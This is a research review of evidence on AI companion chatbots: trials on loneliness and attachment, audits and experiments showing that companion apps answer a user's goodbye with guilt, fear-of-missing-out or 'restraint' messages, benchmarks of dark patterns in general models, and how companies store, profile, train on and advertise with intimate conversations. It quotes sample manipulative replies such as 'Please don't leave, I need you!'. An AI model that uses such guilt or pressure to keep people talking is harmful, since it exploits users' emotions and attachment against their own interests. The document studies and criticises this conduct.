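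### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

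None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Fang and colleagues reported some effects of voice and topic in the first version of the paper, from March 2025, so accounts written that spring may describe results that the revised paper does not support.

Making the chatbot more engaging did not make people less lonely over a month in either trial. The results on attachment seem to conflict. Attachment rose with warmth in the British trial, but emotional dependence did not vary with voice or topic in the American one. Different measures probably explain part of this, because being sad that a conversation is over is much milder than being dependent. The chatbot versions also differed less in the American trial. All its participants used ChatGPT, which is friendly by default, whereas Kirk and colleagues removed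 the friendliness for two of their five groups.

Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used them. A person who has just lost a friend, for example, may feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more for the same reason. People who trusted the chatbot more also reported more dependence, but either could cause the other.

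These associations were small. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) put the coefficients in the first version between -0.06 and 0.03. They also point out that the trial had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but they might have fallen without chatbot use.

### Replika against word games

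Guingrich and Graziano's own 21-day trial found no overall effect of Replika on loneliness. It had the control group that the other trials lacked, with half of the 183 participants playing word games such as Wordle instead. It also used a real companion app. But only 155 people finished, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more and could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The researchers also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which ruled out much of what people use a companion for.

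Participants who saw Replika as more human were more likely to report that it had helped their relationships with other people. By day 21 the correlation was 0.71. But seeing it as human did not correlate significantly with their scores on a separate social health questionnaire. They may have noticed benefits that the questionnaire missed, or given a chatbot they liked generous ratings throughout.

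The Replika group also wanted company more than the word-game group did after one and two weeks, but not after three. Talking to a chatbot may remind people that they would like to talk to someone. They might then seek out other people or return to the chatbot, and the trial cannot show which.

When Guingrich and Graziano followed up four weeks after the trial ended, only 22% of the Replika group said they had carried on, compared with 62% of the word-game group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites this as evidence that complicates the view that companion apps are inherently addictive. It also tempers the British results, because most of the Replika group stopped when they were free to do so.

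Even so, six of the 65 people who answered were still using Replika a month later, although none had sought it out for the study. A company can build a business by keeping one user in eleven, and the questions about dependence and data apply to the users who stay.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe two other studies of similar length. In 2021, Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk to Mitsuku, an older chatbot, seven times over three weeks. Participants liked it less and told it less as time went on. In a five-week study reported in 2025, Chandra and colleagues encouraged people to discuss their feelings with chatbots such as ChatGPT, and found that they became more attached but not more dependent. Better models may explain why attachment grew in the later study, though the studies also differed in their instructions and in how often people talked.

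### Trials from 2026

Newer trials mostly support the finding that friendly chatbots do little for loneliness over time. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues studied 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, the students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot did no better than the journal, although Li says the team designed it to be ideally supportive.

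New students are a special case, because the stranger they talk to could become a friend on campus. Someone who is housebound or awake at four in the morning may have no such person to talk to. The trial still weakens the idea that feeling heard is enough, because the chatbot offered plenty of support.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also discusses a more positive result, from a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved people's wellbeing. The companion's purpose may explain the difference. Kirk and colleagues used a general model with no therapeutic training, and a product that helps people build better habits could improve wellbeing even if friendly conversation alone does not. None of these later trials varied the level of warmth, so the evidence for the peak at +0.5 still comes from one experiment with one model.

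### People who choose a companion

Random assignment shows how a chatbot affects people who did not ask for one. A woman who downloads Replika after a divorce has a reason to want it, chooses its personality and can talk to it late at night. Researchers may learn little about her from a trial in which participants use a chatbot for ten supervised minutes a day.

A third of the British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general chatbots, and 4% did so daily. Even a large effect on that 4% would barely change the average across all participants. Guingrich and Graziano found no sign that more vulnerable people reported greater effects on their social lives, but they compared only 31 people with 47.

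*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had already chosen to use Character.AI, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used their chatbots most intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them. Heavy users are therefore likely to remain a rich source of data for a company that stores conversations. Disclosure did not predict heavier use later, which counts against the idea that confiding in a chatbot leads people to use it more.

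People who were still heavily engaged after a year also reported lower wellbeing and less time with others in person. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not check whether it had fallen. People with few friends nearby may talk to chatbots more. The link is also weak. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and this accounted for a difference of only 0.02 in wellbeing. Nearly two-thirds of the original users had dropped out, and the heaviest users were the least likely to return.

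A better way to study voluntary chatbot use is to take the chatbot away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers randomly assigned Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the services and recorded any lapses. The study found that giving up AI made people less lonely and led them to spend more time with others. This is stronger evidence of harm than any correlation with heavy use, because the length of the break was assigned at random.

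Even so, it does not answer the question for companion apps. Participants had to be willing to stop using ChatGPT for $40 a week, which would exclude anyone too attached to accept. People also use ChatGPT for many things besides company, and someone who can't ask it about a spreadsheet may ask a colleague instead. That contact would reduce loneliness even if the chatbot had no human-like cues.

No experiment has yet randomly assigned existing users to slightly warmer or cooler versions of their AI companions, then tracked how often the users return, what they reveal and how they fare. Outside researchers would struggle to justify such an experiment, because Replika's users were so distressed when the company changed their companions in 2023. Companion companies could easily run one, since they already test new features by changing the product for some users and comparing the results.

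## Audits of companion apps and their farewell messages

Outside researchers can audit a companion app by opening an account and recording what the app does. These audits show that manipulative design is common. In one audit, five of six apps often responded to a goodbye with guilt, bait or pressure to stay. In another, all five apps combined simulated affection with techniques for selling subscriptions. It is less clear why the apps behave this way, or how much it affects people who have used them for months.

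### What happens when a user says goodbye

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that nearly a quarter of users of three companion apps said goodbye before leaving, though they could have just closed the app. Users were more likely to say goodbye after longer conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still reply. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the research, calls this moment "commercially exploitable".

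The team audited the commercial companion apps Replika, Character.ai, Chai, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Flourish. A GPT model played the user and exchanged four pairs of casual messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a scripted goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times per app, or 1,200 times in total, starting a new account or conversation each time. Two people classified the replies, with almost perfect agreement.

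PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, never did.

Different versions of the research give different averages. The later figure, 37%, covers the five apps other than Flourish. An earlier figure of 43% matches the average for PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika and Character.ai, so it probably excludes Chai as well. The share across all 1,200 replies is 31%. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that five of six companies used the tactics, while HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* reports that all five platforms did, because only the first count includes Flourish. The 37% figure is the best single summary of the mainstream apps, though it doesn't show the fourfold difference between Chai and PolyBuzz.

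The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in experiments. The last two columns of the table give the results.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Further messages per person | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | The companion wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 0.23 | 46 |
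| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | The companion grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
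| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

Some of these are relationship-based dark patterns, which exploit the obligations people feel towards one another. A countdown timer on a shopping site works because people overvalue what is scarce, whereas "I need you" can work only if the user feels, even briefly, that leaving would hurt someone. According to the HBS AI Institute, De Freitas argues that companions seem to need care as well as provide it, so users can come to feel responsible for them. The fear-of-missing-out message depends much less on human-likeness, since a pop-up could make the same appeal to a shopper about to close a web page.

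The audit can't show whether anyone at these companies intended the chatbots to plead with users to stay. Like other human-like language, the pleas could come from a company's instructions or from training. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular role-play characters at random, and a jealous character who tries to stop a user from leaving may be behaving as its fans want.

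Flourish shows that companion apps built on language models don't have to use these tactics. It gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate is very likely below 2%. One app is not enough evidence that a focus on wellbeing makes the difference. The other companies could have found the problem in their own products with the same simple test.

### Whether the tactics work

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with more than 3,300 US adults in total. In the first, 1,161 people spent 15 minutes talking to "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Everyone then had to send a goodbye, and Jessie gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

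Every tactic tested kept people longer than the neutral reply did. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds after the neutral reply, compared with 3.60 messages and 98 seconds after the fear-of-missing-out reply. The other tactics added between 0.7 and 1.4 messages and between 26 and 47 seconds.

The largest reported effect, "up to 14x" more messages, is an increase of about 3.4 messages divided by the 0.23 that people sent after a neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic added about 15 words and 82 seconds per person. The multiple is large because hardly anyone replies to a neutral goodbye, and the "12.5 times" claim about disclosure has the same weakness.

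Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply, and 75% of these people restated that they were going. About 43% were polite about it. One person reassured the companion before adding, "You take care of yourself too." Others objected, and one asked whether the companion was threatening them. The tactics therefore look less effective at holding people's interest than the message counts suggest, although a company that tracked only those counts would record a success. They also look harder to defend, because most of those who kept writing had to repeat that they wanted to leave.

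Participants also rated how they felt when Jessie replied. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out line. Anger was associated with more messages and words after all five tactics, but not with more time, which fits people sending a short retort. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. Guilt may need a closer bond than people can form with an unfamiliar chatbot in 15 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether guilt would keep a long-term user from leaving.

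The second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the fear-of-missing-out reply after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The reply was equally effective at keeping people talking in both cases. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment unchanged. This supports calling the tactic manipulative, since people stayed longer without expecting to enjoy the conversation more.

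However, curiosity accounted for only about 0.3 extra messages per person in that experiment, whereas the same line had added 3.4 in the first. Ordinary courtesy may explain much of the rest. When someone says they have one more thing to tell you, it is polite to ask what it is and then respond. The neutral reply, by contrast, closed the conversation. A comparison with a harmless question, such as "Same time tomorrow?", would show how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from giving people something to answer.

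Harvard VPAL adds that curiosity has less influence on people who think the app is trying to manipulate them. This gives some defence, but only to users who notice the tactic.

### What the tactics cost companies

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a companion from an invented company, Companiona. The cruder tactics, restraint and emotional neglect, raised people's intention to stop using the app from 46 points to 74 and 70 respectively. Both also made people much more willing to warn others and more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued.

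The fear-of-missing-out line kept people longest and had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. If companies respond only to complaints and cancellations, they have good reason to remove "I need you" but little reason to remove "one more thing".

Most of these participants had no existing relationship with the companion. Someone who has talked to one every night for a year might leave in disgust, stay out of guilt or be glad that it seems to miss them. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer chatbots made people sadder to say goodbye, which suggests that attached users could be more susceptible to these tactics. But no participant in the farewell experiments saw the tactics more than once, so it remains unknown whether repeated pleas wear down users' resistance or become easy to ignore.

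### Simulated affection as a sales technique

*Playing Games with My Heart*, a study led from Trinity College Dublin, examined a new customer's whole experience of companion apps in November 2025, of which farewells are a small part. From more than 130 apps, the team chose five widely used ones that focus on relationships and let users customise a character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script on each app, signing up, trying the free features, then buying and cancelling a subscription. For the stages after sign-up, two people independently marked each recording.

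They counted an interface as a dark pattern if it manipulated information or choices to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended it.

| App | Missing or misleading information | Skewed or restricted choices | Other dark patterns | Human-like features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 25 |
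| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 58 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 51 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 171 |

These are counts, not rates, so an app with more screens gave the researchers more to mark. The "other" category is the least certain, because annotators disagreed about 12% of its entries.

Paradot had three times as many human-like features as Linky but slightly fewer dark patterns. Many of the patterns could appear in any mobile game. For example, the subscribe button was large while the option to decline was a small "X", and HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad every time the user opened a chat. These features justify consumer protection, but they provide little evidence about human-like design.

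Other features monetized the relationship. Replika's avatar stood in the background of the subscription screen and expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it. Paradot told users that their companion was forming memories, then asked them to upgrade when they tried to view those memories. Paradot also promised that paying would make the companion "smarter, more emotionally aware". Linky, Paradot and Replika gave the relationship a level, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy". All five apps had their own currency, which makes it harder to see how much real money something costs. Linky let users gamble its currency on randomly drawn cards.

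This is good evidence that companies can make money from attachment without selling data. It doesn't show how many users pay because of their attachment, since the researchers made the purchases themselves.

Of the 171 human-like features, 61 implied that the companion had internal states, such as emotions or hunger. Another 46 implied that it could act in the physical world, for example by meeting the user for coffee. The researchers found 84 features in model-generated text or other content and 67 in the interface, and could not assign the other 20 to either category. Training can't explain the features in the interface. People designed Paradot's character profiles, which list a job and a home city, and Replika's diary, which describes what the companion did and thought while the user was away.

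The diary links simulated feelings to data collection. Some entries seemed to prompt users to discuss particular subjects and reveal more about themselves. The researchers did not measure whether users did so, but the diary suggests a specific, testable way that human-like design could aid surveillance.

The team also told each companion that they would unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi asked them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Replika and Linky asked for a reason, and HiWaifu's character tried to make them feel mildly guilty before walking away. Paradot produced only a picture of a character with a blank expression. One message per app is too few to show how often this happens, but most of the replies resemble those in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, which did not include four of these five apps.

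Many users like the behaviour that the researchers marked as human-like. The team searched 13,984 Google Play reviews and examined the 20 that best matched each kind of behaviour on each app. Among these, comments on human-likeness were more common in favourable reviews (an average of 5.5 per app) than in unfavourable ones (3.2). Users complained far more about performance problems, including companions that forgot what they had been told, than about human-likeness. The samples are small, but they are a reason not to assume that every human-like feature is harmful.

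### Privacy policies and changing products

The same team read the apps' privacy policies and terms of use. Linky and Nomi omitted the information about users' rights that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires. Both reserved the right to use data for "any purpose". HiWaifu's terms were unclear about whether the company shared users' messages with third parties, and Paradot's about how far users could control tracking. It was also unclear whether conversations could be used to train AI models.

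The researchers conclude that the phrase "any purpose" breaches the GDPR, because the law requires companies to use data only for stated purposes. This is their interpretation, not a regulator's ruling. A policy also shows only what a company permits itself to do, so evidence of how companies use conversations has to come from other sources.

The interfaces sometimes encouraged users to give up protections. Linky suggested that they turn off their VPN, which hides their location from the services they visit. All the apps had at least one default setting that worked against the user, such as making profiles public. Every app's terms implied that users were responsible for their own safety, and all the companies except Replika's could change their terms immediately without notice. Such changes matter more for a companion app than for most software, because a user who objects to the new terms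 may have to give up a relationship.

Audits like this one go out of date quickly. The researchers cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025, and they describe their findings as a snapshot. Companies also change existing products. *CompanionBench* (2026) notes that Character.AI banned open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025, after De Freitas and colleagues ran their experiments. The walk-through also covered only early use on Android by an account set up as a man looking for female characters, so the apps might have behaved differently with another user, or with the same user six months later.

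### Tests of general-purpose models

Many people seek emotional support from general chatbots, whose behaviour depends heavily on the underlying model. Researchers usually test these models with benchmarks, giving each model the same prompts or situations and having other models grade the replies.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke dark patterns and found one in 48% of replies on average. That figure covers six categories, some of which, such as harmful content and distorted summaries, have little to do with human-likeness. Two are more relevant. "User retention", which means trying to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is, appeared in 77% of replies to the prompts for that category. "Anthropomorphization", which means presenting the chatbot as a person or something else it is not,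 appeared in 35%. Its rate ranged from 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76% for Mixtral 8x7B, so developers evidently have considerable control over it.

*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to nearly 40 newer models and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. Attempts at user retention remained common, at 72% in Chinese and 75% in English, but anthropomorphization appeared in only 4% and 2% of replies, respectively. These figures don't establish a trend from the earlier test, because the prompts and graders had changed, but they show that models that rarely pretended to be people still acted like friends. A rule that only stopped chatbots from claiming to be human would therefore not prevent most of this behaviour.

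Liu and colleagues found that the overall share of English replies containing dark patterns ranged from 12% for the best model, Claude Opus 4 in its thinking mode, to 44% for the worst, Gemma 3 27B. The prompts were written to provoke bad behaviour, so neither percentage estimates how often dark patterns occur in ordinary use.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) used longer and friendlier conversations. A model played the user in 960 five-exchange dialogues with each of four chatbots from 2024. In one example, the simulated user described feeling anxious at parties and asked how the chatbot coped with uncomfortable situations. The chatbot replied as if it went to parties too, saying that it found deep breaths helpful and sometimes stepped outside.

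Such claims were less common than empathy, validation and other relationship-building behaviours. These behaviours and the use of "I" dominated in all four chatbots. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers encourage models to be friendly but train them not to mention a family or childhood. That would also explain the split between the two categories in *DarkBench+*.

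For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the chatbot's first reply. Tests of single replies therefore miss many of these behaviours, but this doesn't show that chatbots become more human-like during a conversation. A rare behaviour that was equally likely in all five replies would first appear after the opening reply about 80% of the time. A human-like reply was more likely after another human-like reply, which is better evidence of a build-up, though a personal topic could prompt both.

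Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether their scores matched people's impressions. They had 1,101 people talk to a version of Gemini with either many or few of the human-like behaviours. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people rated the first version 4.0 and the second 3.25. The scores therefore predict how human a chatbot seems, but not whether people will trust it or confide in it.

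*INTIMA* measures companionship more directly, with 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours. In all four models the researchers tested, including Claude 4 and o3-mini, replies that reinforced companionship were much more common than replies that maintained boundaries. A lonely user may want such reinforcement, and the researchers accept that both emotional support and boundaries matter for wellbeing.

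The newest scores come from MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which covers ten recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in 48,540 simulated conversations. In emotional conversations, the models often encouraged healthy ways of coping. But they avoided asking for continued engagement in only 1.7% of cases, and avoided pet names and terms of endearment in only 13.3%. On some criteria they did worse with simulated teenagers than with adults. For example, they gave emotional support without signs of encouraging dependence 20 percentage points less often.

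These scores are less precise than the total number of conversations suggests. The benchmark tests each of its 809 measures in six conversations per model, or 60 across all ten models. The 1.7% therefore appears to represent one conversation out of 60, and the 13.3% eight. MIT Media Lab describes the conversations as stress tests, and some definitions are still under review. It matters a lot, for instance, whether a routine offer to keep talking counts as asking for continued engagement. Even so, the scores suggest that newer models still invite people to stay.

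In these tests, a companion can be warm and convincing as a character but still give poor support. *CompanionBench* scores models on choosing the right moments to challenge a user, leave a problem unsolved for a while or wait before inviting deeper disclosure. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom.

Benchmarks usually send prompts straight to the model through a programming interface, whereas people use finished products to which the company has added hidden instructions, memory and safeguards. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares ChatGPT's programming interface with its chat interface in 56 long conversations about delusional and conspiratorial ideas, and notes that researchers almost never test the chat interfaces people use. A low score for a model therefore doesn't guarantee that a companion app built on it will behave the same way, because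 the app's maker can instruct the model to plead with users who try to leave.

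## What companies do with intimate conversations

An audit can record how a companion app behaves towards its users, but not what the company later does with their messages. Evidence of that comes from privacy policies, regulators' investigations, court filings and users' exported data. Companies store intimate conversations, condense them into lasting profiles and train models on parts of them. Character.AI is also trying to sell its adult users' chat histories along with the rest of its business. There is much less evidence that companies use confessions to target the people who made them.

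Suppose a woman called Anna tells her AI companion that she has been depressed since her divorce. A particular use of that message is proven if the company has admitted it or a regulator or researcher has documented it. It is permitted if the terms Anna accepted allow it, whether or not it happens. A use that is neither proven nor permitted is only feared. Lawyers tend to draft these terms broadly, to cover uses the company may never make.

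### Storage and staff access

In *What's On Your Mind?*, Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 Android apps for mental health and life coaching, including Replika and Talkie. They typed an unusual phrase into the apps with a chat feature and looked for it in the network traffic. The five chat apps whose traffic they could decrypt all sent the phrase to each company's own servers.

The company that runs a chatbot decides how long to keep users' conversations. Luka, which makes Replika, told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it stores personal data in encrypted databases hosted by Amazon in the United States and keeps it for "as long as it deems reasonably necessary" to give users a good experience. These answers appear in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that fined Luka €5 million. Encryption helps prevent outsiders from reading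 the data, but a company must be able to process the contents of messages that its software answers.

*The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic AI platforms: Replika, Nomi, Grok's companion Ani, and the Chinese services Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye. Most have similarly open-ended terms, saying only that they keep data for as long as necessary or as the law requires. Only Nomi promises to delete data immediately and permanently.

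All three Western platforms also reserve the right to let authorised staff look at users' content. Luka told the Garante that it uses human review to evaluate its model and develop filters for harmful content, but it did not say that reviewers know whose messages they are reading. There is proof that messages are stored, but no documented case of a stranger reading a message like Anna's with her name attached, although the platforms permit it.

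### Memory and inference

Memory features reduce a year of long, repetitive conversation to short statements about the user. These statements help the chatbot sound familiar, but they also let anyone else who obtains them learn about the user without reading the transcript.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined health information in the full ChatGPT conversation histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who had donated them to a research project in February 2026. A language model classified all 179,057 conversations. It identified personal health data in 21.31% of them, or about 38,000, and rated 3.62% as high or extreme privacy risk because of details such as stigmatised conditions or precise locations.

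The first figure is broad because the researchers counted diet, exercise and sleep habits as health data, along with symptoms and HIV. But software had already removed names and places from the conversations, so the researchers may have underestimated how many could identify someone. People willing to donate their entire history may also have less to hide than other users.

The researchers then checked whether the user's message before each entry in ChatGPT's memory contained a request such as "remember this", in English, Portuguese, Hindi or Urdu, allowing for misspellings. More than 95% of the entries followed no such request. If Anna mentions her depression while asking for help with a job application letter, the system may therefore store it even though she only wanted the letter. Memory also tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. A few weeks of low mood could stay in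 her profile as a depressive disorder long after she had recovered.

Zaman and Hoque describe this as saving information without consent. Their test doesn't establish a lack of consent, because some people leave the memory feature on so that it will save things automatically. According to the researchers, OpenAI's documentation of its older memory system says that users direct what ChatGPT remembers, and the result does contradict that. OpenAI presents its newer system, Dreaming, as a background process that learns from many conversations, so automatic saving is now an advertised feature.

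The study is strong evidence that a general chatbot accumulates intimate information, but weak evidence that human-like design is the reason. Zaman and Hoque suggest that empathetic language encourages people to confide, but they also point out that doctors are scarce and expensive in the four countries, which gives people a good reason to describe their symptoms to a free chatbot whether or not it sounds empathetic.

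### Training models on conversations

Most of the six romantic platforms use conversations to improve their models, and three offer no way to refuse.

| Platform | How users can refuse training | Other notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (Ani) | A setting | Terms license content for "any purpose", while the privacy policy excludes marketing |
| Nomi | No way to refuse | Terms allow the company to use content in a "financing, sale, [or] transfer" of the service |
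| Replika | No way to refuse | Users grant a "perpetual, irrevocable, and sublicensable" licence to their content |
| Maoxiang | A setting or a request to the company | Privacy policy includes marketing among the purposes |
| Zhumengdao | A request to the company | Privacy policy cites legal duties to keep logs |
| Xingye | No way to refuse | Licence comes with strict liability terms for users |

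A court could well hold a company to the specific promise next to an opt-out switch in its settings, whatever a general licence elsewhere allows, so Zhan and colleagues go too far in arguing that the broad licences defeat the purpose of the opt-outs. Their more worrying point is that what users have consented to can change without their noticing. Outside Europe, Grok's terms let the company announce a change just by putting a new date at the top of the document.

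These documents show what companies are permitted to do with conversations. Luka also described what it did with Replika conversations, because the Garante asked. It said it refined its model using users' reactions to replies, such as "love" or "offensive", their satisfaction ratings, and short snippets of chat that gave the ratings context. It said it removed names, addresses and other identifiers from the snippets and shuffled the snippets. On this basis, it told the Garante that it did not use personal data for training.

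Whether that is right depends on what the snippets contained. "My husband left me for the head teacher at our village school" includes no name, address or phone number, but anyone in the village could identify the speaker. Removing identifiers protects someone who clicked a reaction button better than someone who described their divorce. Users who change their minds can delete a message, but that does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

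### The fine against Replika's maker

The Garante first acted in February 2023, when it ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. It suspended the order in June, on conditions that included an age check and a better privacy policy. It issued its fine in April 2025, in a decision that covers the app as it was on 2 February 2023.

The main finding on data is that Replika's policy didn't connect its legal grounds for processing personal data to particular uses, and gave no ground at all for developing the language model. Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six grounds, such as consent or a contract, for each use of personal data. Replika's policy stated only in general terms that it processed data when this was necessary for the service, when the user had consented, or when the law otherwise authorised it. An Italian user therefore could not have found out what entitled Luka to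 train on her conversations.

The Garante also objected to Luka's privacy policy, which was available only in English, was hard to find and gave no storage period. It did not distinguish between using messages to reply to someone and using them to improve the model. Luka officially excluded minors but did not check anyone's age. The app asked for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users even when they said they were children. The Garante's press release *AI* (2025) adds that the age check Luka later introduced still had several deficiencies.

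The fine was for violations concerning Replika's legal grounds for processing data, its transparency and its age checks. The authority did not find that Luka had sold conversations or used them for advertising. Luka had told the authority in 2023 that it did neither, and that it shared conversations only with essential service providers. This is the company's own account, and Luka did not respond to the formal charges when the authority sent them in 2024. When the authority announced the fine, an appeal was pending and the authority had opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model, including whether it had properly anonymised the data.

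The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive information, such as health data. Luka argued that it did not collect such data, because users shared it spontaneously, and that this sharing amounted to explicit consent. If that were right, the better a companion was at getting people to open up, the more sensitive data its maker could legally process. The authority cited the rule on sensitive data in its 2023 emergency order but left it out of the formal charges a year later.

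### Advertising

If the surveillance argument is right, Anna's confession should eventually influence the ads she sees. Two large companies have said they use conversations to choose ads, though both have excluded conversations like hers.

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's interactions with its AI to personalise posts and ads on its platforms, starting that December. Its example was someone who chats about hiking and then sees ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not base ads on conversations about subjects such as health, religion, sexual orientation or political views. How much this protects Anna depends on how Meta classifies what she writes. "I've been depressed for months" is plainly about health, but "I can't sleep since he left" could count as being about a relationship, and companies that sell mattresses or dating subscriptions would want to advertise to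 someone who wrote it.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would place labelled ads below answers and choose them based on the subject of the conversation, past chats and how the user had responded to earlier ads. Advertisers would receive overall figures such as views and clicks, but no conversations. OpenAI also said that ads would not influence answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health, and that users could turn personalisation off.

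The companies' own statements prove that they use conversation data in advertising, at least for everyday subjects. This fits the prediction step in Zuboff's model. The companies can charge advertisers for access to a suitable audience without handing over Anna's diary. They have good commercial reasons to keep the conversations to themselves, since an advertiser who owned the data would no longer need Meta or OpenAI.

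The practices of smaller apps are harder to establish. Georgiou and colleagues checked 25 apps for trackers, pieces of other companies' code that report on how people use an app. They found that 24 of the apps contained at least one tracker that the privacy policy did not name. Talkie contained 21 trackers and disclosed none. When the researchers used Talkie, it contacted eight advertising domains, including those of TikTok and Unity.

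The researchers could see whom the apps contacted, but generally not what information the trackers received. The results show no sign that Talkie sent its users' messages to advertisers. Even without the messages, an advertising network could learn something sensitive, such as that someone opens a therapy app every night at three o'clock. The researchers also caution against assuming deliberate misconduct, since developers often add ready-made code without checking what data it sends.

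Zhan and colleagues found that Replika's privacy policy lists marketing as a purpose for using data, although Luka had told the Garante that it did not use conversations for marketing. Both statements could be true if the company uses email addresses but not chats for marketing, but readers of the policy have no way to check.

Many apps also send messages to another company's model. Fourteen of the 25 mental health apps disclose that an outside AI provider processes user data, but only five name the provider. Anna may know that her companion's maker has her message but not that a second company has handled it.

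### Agents that use connected accounts

Personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots, act through accounts that their users connect, so they depend less on self-disclosure for intimate data. A companion has a record of Anna's depression because she mentioned it. An agent with access to her email and calendar could infer it from a pharmacy receipt and a weekly appointment, and could find out about her divorce from her lawyer's letters, even if she had never discussed either. It could also collect information about her husband, who had not consented.

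The same access also lets an agent send information out. An agent that books a therapist has to give the clinic some information about Anna, and a careless one might share more than she would have. The product cannot work without access to her accounts, but the concern that a provider would combine their contents into a psychological profile and use it for advertising is speculative for now.

Agents also change when trust matters. A user decides what to reveal to a companion in every conversation, but her main decision with an agent comes when she connects an account, and she may never think about what it contains again. A friendly manner could make that decision easier, but the experiments on human-like chatbots measured what people typed, not which accounts they would connect.

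### Breaches, courts and police

Intimate records can cause serious harm even when the company that holds them doesn't intend to exploit them. In 2020, criminals who had copied the patient database of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, demanded a ransom. The company refused, and the records of 36,000 patients became public. Georgiou and colleagues report that many of the patients also faced extortion and that a few took their own lives. The case didn't involve human-like design, since the records were notes by human therapists, but a companion app may hold more detail than any therapist writes down. In 2025, security researchers found that millions of private messages from two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had been left exposed online.

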